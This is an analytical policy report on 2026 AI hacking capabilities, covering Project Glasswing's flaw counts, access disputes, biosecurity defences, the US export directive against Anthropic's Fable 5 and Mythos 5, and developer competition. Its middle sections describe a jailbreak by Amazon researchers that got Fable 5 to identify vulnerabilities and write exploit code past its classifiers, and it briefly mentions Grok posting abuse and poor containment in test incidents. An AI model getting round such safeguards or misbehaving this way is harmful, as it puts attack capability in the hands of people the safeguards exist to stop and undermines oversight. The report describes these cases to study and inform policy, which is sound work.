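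By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version. The partners reported these figures through Anthropic, and most of the flaws were still secret at the time.

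Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gave these totals for all its models on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
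| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws after almost seven months. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic said then that most reports were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for the early reports, though many others are recent. Anthropic had also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

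Too few people are available to check and fix flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidate flaws by November, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the model to find flaws and write patches, but someone who knows the software still has to decide whether a patch is safe.

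Independent checks make the results look weaker. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's severity ratings with those of software maintainers. Of the flaws both had rated, Anthropic's model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he used Anthropic's own records.

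Garrity's November update, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Nobody has publicly explained the difference. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity questioned how these figures fit with a claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. They can fit partly because Anthropic counts a real flaw as a success even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer never intends to fix it.

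Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 of them, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low in severity. Vulnerabilities may be unusually hard to find in software as well tested as curl. Even so, each false report takes time that a maintainer could spend on a fix.

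The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the head start was as large as Anthropic suggested. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The UK AI Security Institute's tests and Mozilla's experience support a large jump in overall hacking ability. But Anthropic acknowledges that public models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, so attackers could start searching without waiting for Mythos.

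At the recent pace, clearing the backlog of 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three and a half years. Garrity recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, which implies that about 100 more were patched each month until November. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports are mistaken and some fixes go uncounted. But open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within four to seven months, and even much faster patching would not clear the backlog in that time.

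Companies that fix their own code have done much better. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws using a model already on general sale. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), drawing on the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. So a head start of a few months can be very useful to a company with a large security team, even if volunteers cannot keep up.

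### Who had to wait

The first partners given access to Anthropic's Mythos were mostly large American technology firms. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) describes complaints from excluded providers of operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, which hackers often target. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that several large US banks also had the model while European banks were still waiting. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse.

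Governments had unequal access too. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, which it had not been able to test. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested the model and published its results.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water and health care. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible when places are scarce, but it favours a company that sells software to hospitals over the hospitals themselves.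 Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, and it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Wider access also increases risk, because each new partner is another place from which a criminal or spy could gain access to the model. In October, Anthropic replaced the single programme with three tiers for vetted security professionals, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-6 Astra. This makes admission more orderly but doesn't help a small utility that has no security professional to apply.

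### Do flaw-finding tools favour defenders?

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society has been through a similar change before. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and other tools analyse the paths a program can take. Anyone could download many of these tools, yet they mainly strengthened defence because defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems being tested.

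Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that such changes are painless. In the internet's early years, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and want these institutions to have the kind of AI-assisted testing that technology companies already get.

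But fuzzers are an imperfect precedent. A fuzzer typically produces a crash, and someone with scarce skills then has to work out whether the crash can be turned into an attack. Mythos Preview can often do both jobs on its own. This gives defenders better evidence of which flaws matter, but it also removes an obstacle that held back less skilled attackers.

The evidence on actual attacks so far mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Open Source Security (2026) notes that, in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws rose sharply but the number that attackers exploited did not grow from the year before. Hackaday reports roughly 95,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026, of which only about 200 had reached the US government's list of those known to be under attack.

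Such counts leave out undetected attacks and can understate the harm, since a single compromise can have many victims. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes an attacker who exploited one web-testing platform to plant malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN. Most of the year's data also comes from a time when developers still restricted the strongest hacking models.

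Hospitals and utilities are exposed mainly because a patch protects only those who install it. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner for an update, and a water company may depend on a supplier that has gone out of business. Some connected devices stay in service for 20 years. Releasing a patch can make late installers less safe, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Help Net Security reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found at least one operation in which AI turned new patches into working attacks without human help.

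When attackers began exploiting a flaw in the remote-access program OpenSSH in November, the US government gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Few schools could respond that quickly. Such organisations may be better off investing in protections that work even if a patch arrives late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, separating critical equipment from the internet and keeping backups.

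Kapoor and Narayanan's claim therefore seems right for companies that write software and can update it centrally, but doubtful for organisations that run old software with few staff. Giving the software companies a head start doesn't automatically protect these organisations, and may briefly put them at greater risk.

### Biology takes longer

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because owners of important software could use the model privately to find and patch flaws, and a few weeks might have been enough. Their main point is that biology is much harder, because nobody can send everyone an update that makes them immune. The record of open-source patching suggests that a few weeks was optimistic even for cybersecurity.

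A person who knows how to make a biological weapon would still need to obtain a pathogen or the materials to make it, gain access to suitable equipment, carry out delicate laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and spread it effectively. Much of the laboratory skill is tacit, meaning it is learned by practice and hard to write down. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen defences at these later steps now, by tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to use AI to look for gaps.

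Synthesis screening is one important measure. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it denies the user a key resource. It works whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if they use none. But it protects well only if almost every supplier does it, since a customer refused by one company can try another.

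Other measures apply after an attack has begun. Testing hospital patients and sewage for unusual pathogens can reveal an outbreak early. Stockpiled masks and protective suits let hospitals and essential services keep working, while vaccines and treatments reduce deaths. Most of these measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money isn't wasted if no AI-assisted attack comes.

These defences take time to build. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and producing enough for the world took much longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that the United States cannot wait for a dangerous model and prepare while officials hold it back. Near-perfect protection from pathogens would be almost impossible in any case. They argue that long delays would become normal if the government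 relied only on approving models before release. They recommend starting screening, surveillance and stockpiling well before a model makes them urgent.

They also worry that the government might not learn of the danger in time. Developers are deliberately improving their models at biological research, and dangerous skills may come with that improvement. Without a legal duty to report those skills, a company's executives might hesitate to tell an administration that could ban the product, and officials would lose some of the time they have to prepare.

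How urgent this is depends on how much AI helps with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use AI models. They attempted tasks that together represented steps in making a virus from genetic material. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain.

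The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling.

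The trial is good evidence that success on written biology tests didn't translate into laboratory success for beginners using the models of mid-2025. It is weak evidence about the present, because those models are more than a year old and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills novices lack and might benefit from AI in other ways. The safest reading is that practical skill was still a substantial barrier in 2025, which gave governments some time to build defences.

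### Who has to act

Governments have done little with that time, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this is the main practical obstacle to their approach. A legislature has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to warn thousands of hospitals, schools and companies and help them respond. They think decades of accumulating procedures and veto points have left the US federal government bad at this. They found no concrete federal action even on measures with broad support, such as transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers.

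Restricting a few AI companies is politically easier than building resilience. The president can often do it alone, and the immediate costs fall on companies that people already blame for the danger. Resilience takes money from public budgets and from organisations that did nothing to create the risk, often years before any attack, and if it works there may be no visible result.

The record in cybersecurity is mixed. S&P Global reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to give government and private defenders prioritised information about threats and fixes. This should help organisations decide what to patch first, but they still need staff to do the patching. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports deep cuts to the staff and funding of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure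 Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and water systems.

This weakens the case for relying on resilience alone. It is unfair to compare restriction as governments practise it, with smuggling and loopholes, to a well-funded resilience programme that doesn't exist. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restriction fails suddenly, because one breakthrough that makes training cheap could release a capability into a society that has not prepared. That is a strong reason to build defences, but it doesn't show that governments will build them, or that delay is useless while they try. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would begin with what the executive branch can do by itself, such as hiring technical staff and developing tests for open models. The larger programme needs money and hiring powers from Congress, and in July they thought a major AI bill was unlikely to pass in 2026.

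## What happened when the US government restricted released models in June 2026?

With no major AI law in prospect, the US government turned in June 2026 to powers it already had. Within a month it set up a voluntary review of new models, barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models already on the market, asked OpenAI to hold back another, and lifted the restrictions on Anthropic. It had never before used export controls against particular AI models. Access changed as follows:

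| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Project Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government-approved list | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | The public | The approved US organisations, with talks about adding others | Selected partners, then the public on 9 July |

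### A voluntary review

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models did well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

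The order had been contentious even though it explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Some officials wanted much stricter regulation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for requiring developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines.

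### Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, long before the framework was due. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 went on general sale. Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards, including trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches only requests that are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made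 the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI had promised some customers it would keep none of theirs.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. American officials had therefore been able to test the model before the new review process existed.

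### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Cyber Security News, the requirement covered sending either model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last category included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department threatened prosecution.

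The letter did not bar Americans from using the models or restrict Anthropic's other models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut both models off for everyone. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a ban on worldwide access, which was the letter's effect but not what it ordered.

Checking nationality would have been difficult even with more notice. Many people use a model through their employer's account or inside another company's product, where Anthropic may not know who they are. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* describes one such customer, Legion, a California company that makes drafting tools for lawyers and has software developers in Canada. Only its American staff could lawfully have kept using Fable 5.

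### When is using a model an export?

US export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to India. These rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens.

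A hosted model fits this scheme badly. When a developer in Toronto sends a request to Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the developer receives only text, which isn't enough to copy the model or learn how to build one. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had these opinions on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

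The government could argue that the output matters more than the weights. If a model gives a foreign intelligence service working exploit code, something of military value has crossed the border. Mayer Brown considers it possible that the letter is aimed more narrowly at offensive outputs, rather than at AI models in general. But on that reading, it is hard to see why a licence requirement should cover someone who uses the model to draft court filings.

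Commerce sent what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers:

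- the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person. The 2018 act also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, which the letter did not identify.

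The January 2025 AI Diffusion framework was more limited. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that it covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, and also closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful published model, presumably because there is little point in restricting a model when people can download a stronger one for free. At the time, BIS thought no existing model met the threshold. Because the framework controlled only copies of the weights, it would not have stopped a Canadian from chatting with Fable 5, even if the Trump administration had enforced it.

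### How serious was the bypass?

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026), relaying other outlets, says Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy allegedly warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials.

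Anthropic called the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The eight included the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick's letter did not cover. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything new. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined by 2025, which supports that argument, although Commerce never said it was applying that standard.

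The administration gave a different account, claiming that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department.

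Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. This evidence is relevant but not conclusive, because an official might reasonably have worried that the same technique would get more out of Fable 5 on a harder target, where weaker models would fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, but it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. In its first statement, Anthropic also mentioned only the identification of minor flaws, whereas its 30 June account included the exploit code.

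News Anyway also passes on a report that, four days before the directive, a red-team leader at the UK institute spoke of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The account is third-hand, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found such a jailbreak. If the remark is accurate, it is a better reason for concern than Amazon's report, because a universal jailbreak would have given the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

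### Partial return, and a request to OpenAI

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Reddie (2026), Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners. He kept the right to change the list at any time and to bring the restrictions back. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

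OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted the company to release them first to a small group of government-approved partners. It calls this the government's first such request to an American developer before a release. Quartz (2026) puts the number of partners at 20 and quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

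OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* announced the limited release on 26 June. It objected to making such a process permanent because that would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. OpenAI had tested Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, and rated it below the Critical level for hacking. In tests on two browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

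Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models within hours of a letter.

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began. Reuters could not immediately confirm that Commerce had approved the release, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*.

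### What Anthropic changed

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

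Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Commerce acted, though Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI reached this view.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It agreed to report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

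With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. There is much less public evidence about the others. A scale like this would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June, but they would still have had to agree on the scores and on how high a score justifies a recall.

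### A necessary backstop or an arbitrary power?

One reading of the case is that deployment controls can fail and the state needs a way to step in. Anthropic wrote the safeguards, judged how serious the breach was and earned money from keeping the model on sale. An outside company found a gap within days of release, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier only after the government intervened. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, if the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

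The case also shows how quickly a hosted model can be withdrawn. Fable 5 went from being on general sale to having no customers in a single evening. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would have had very little effect.

But whether the government needed to intervene in this case depends on evidence it has not shown. Nobody has publicly linked the Amazon technique to an actual attack. The timing of the new classifier also doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have ignored the problem, since one can hardly expect a company to retrain a safeguard in three days.

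The public facts better support the opposing reading, that restriction without published standards is arbitrary. Commerce gave no detailed reason in its letter and no test that Anthropic could pass. Kessler confirmed there was no interagency review and said none was necessary. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns by 26 June.

The restrictions were also poorly matched to the stated danger. They barred security researchers in allied countries from using Fable 5, but not American criminals. The executive order issued ten days earlier had been meant to help defenders, yet they also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, even though that model was already limited to vetted partners and the reported bypass concerned Fable 5.

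Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such a process is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. They suspect getting through it may depend at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to hear about. A developer that conceals a problem would then fare better than one whose partners report one.

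The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports speculation that the June letter was part of the same conflict. No public evidence establishes this, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about hacking ability more generally. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes how the older dispute continued in court after a divided panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude.

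The findings of the government's own evaluation are most likely to decide between the two readings. If CAISI had shown before 12 June that the bypass unlocked abilities no other public model had, an emergency order would look reasonable, though clumsy in scope. If the evaluation consisted of Amazon's report and some hurried meetings, the order would be hard to defend. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments, but S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings.

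### Congress, the courts and the November rule

Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked for this evidence on 18 June. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they put twelve questions to Lutnick, including who had carried out the technical evaluation, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before sending the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later said that is-informed letters don't need the approvals that licence applications do, but this doesn't fully answer the question about process, because Commerce's June letter also relied on the emerging-technology power.

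At the July hearing, one member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure. The procedure is voluntary under the order, but Kessler's answer suggests that developers who don't follow it risk a second letter. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation necessarily meant more security.

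Legion had sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive feared the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended the immediate harm and made a ruling on Commerce's authority less likely.

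The BIS rule of November 2026 dealt with remote access to chips, not to models. Holland & Knight notes that the rule also removed the category for model weights that the AI Diffusion framework had created. BIS could still send another letter like the one in June, because it can send one about any item under its jurisdiction, even an item without its own category.

The November rule has a stronger legal basis than the June directive because it requires a licence for physical chips bound for foreign data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS can't use this approach for a model that runs on American servers, since no hardware or weights leave the country. To control who uses such a model from abroad, BIS would have to rely again on the contested claim that using it is an export, or wait for Congress to pass a law that covers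 remote access.

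## Is a catastrophe less likely with few developers or with many?

The disputes of June 2026 were about who could use models that Anthropic and OpenAI had already built. A more basic question is how many organisations should build frontier models. Some people want few developers because they worry that each additional developer adds another chance of a disastrous mistake. Others want many, fearing that a handful of closed projects would escape scrutiny while everyone else came to depend on them.

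### More developers, more chances

Suppose n developers each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their failures are independent. Each gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, so they all do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the risk is about 3% a year with three developers and about 26% with thirty. Nobody has measured p, so these values and all the others used in the formula below are only illustrations.

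Risk accumulates over years as it does over developers. Three developers working for ten years run the same total risk as thirty working for one year, about 26%. Thirty developers working for ten years would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Limiting the number of developers therefore mostly provides more time, which helps only if someone uses it to lower p.

The formula also assigns the same risk to every developer. The thirtieth developer would probably have a weaker model than the first, and perhaps a smaller safety team. If only the most capable models are dangerous, developers far behind the frontier add little risk. But if a model becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, every developer that reaches it adds to the total risk.

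### The unilateralist's curse

Some disasters start with a deliberate choice by someone who means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member cares only about the common good and acts if the step seems worthwhile, but may misjudge it. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, even when the group's average judgement is correct.

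In their model, each member's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A member wrongly goes ahead when the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which with p at 16% is about 40% for three members, 50% for four and more than 99% for thirty.

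The model fits open release well. Suppose thirty companies have AI systems that could help someone make a pathogen, and twenty-nine decide that publishing the weights would be too dangerous. If the thirtieth believes that openness will do more good than harm and publishes its weights, such a system becomes public even though the other companies held theirs back.

Bostrom and colleagues give a similar case from nuclear history. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was keeping nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake. They are more definite that the landowner Thomas Austin made a mistake in 1859, when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia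 to provide "a touch of home". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Shrinking the group is one remedy. The members could also vote, or each could demand stronger evidence before acting. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that whether the curse applies to a group depends on how its members reason. National laws are less helpful, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology can still allow it. If the United States banned open weights, for example, another government could still permit them.

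*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws another criticism from history. It cites the original paper's concession that many advances began with someone who defied the majority. The original paper gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards independent action did them good. For AI, it matters more that nobody can recall published weights, because a society can tolerate many bad experiments only if it can undo them.

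### Does rivalry shorten testing?

Competition could also raise p itself. A company that spends another three months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to test less, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such races are common, and cite American meatpacking, mining and steamboats. They think regulation ends a race by making companies pay for their own accidents. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and has done well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

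Regulators could act against Cruise because a car crash is easy to trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where companies competed to push recommended content and regulators responded slowly, partly because researchers still can't agree on what harm the products cause. Frontier AI often looks more like social media. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital may never learn which model was involved. A developer also can't learn from a true catastrophe the way a carmaker learns from a crash.

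The record for 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that expects very rapid progress, argues that the most aggressive actors set the pace. It cites a July 2025 update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that it says was released without testing. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours before the company took it offline. It was soon back in service. The incident is evidence of careless testing, but it doesn't show that fear of rivals was the cause.

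OpenAI's written rules tie its safeguards more directly to what rivals do. The April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less when a competitor offers the same dangerous capability. But if every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

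Other decisions suggest that developers can be cautious even under competition. OpenAI paused some of its training and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while competition was intense. Anthropic gave Fable 5 much wider safety margins than its earlier models, although it expected them to frustrate customers. The July 2026 test incidents showed poor containment at both companies, but haste is only one possible explanation.

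Many AI company employees seem to doubt that their employers can slow down alone. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, thousands of them signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Comparing how long developers test similar models when a rival is close behind and when none is would provide better evidence, but companies have little reason to publish their testing records.

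Even if rivalry shortens testing, having fewer developers may not help much. Two companies with nearly equal models could rush their testing more than companies in a field of thirty where one has a comfortable lead.

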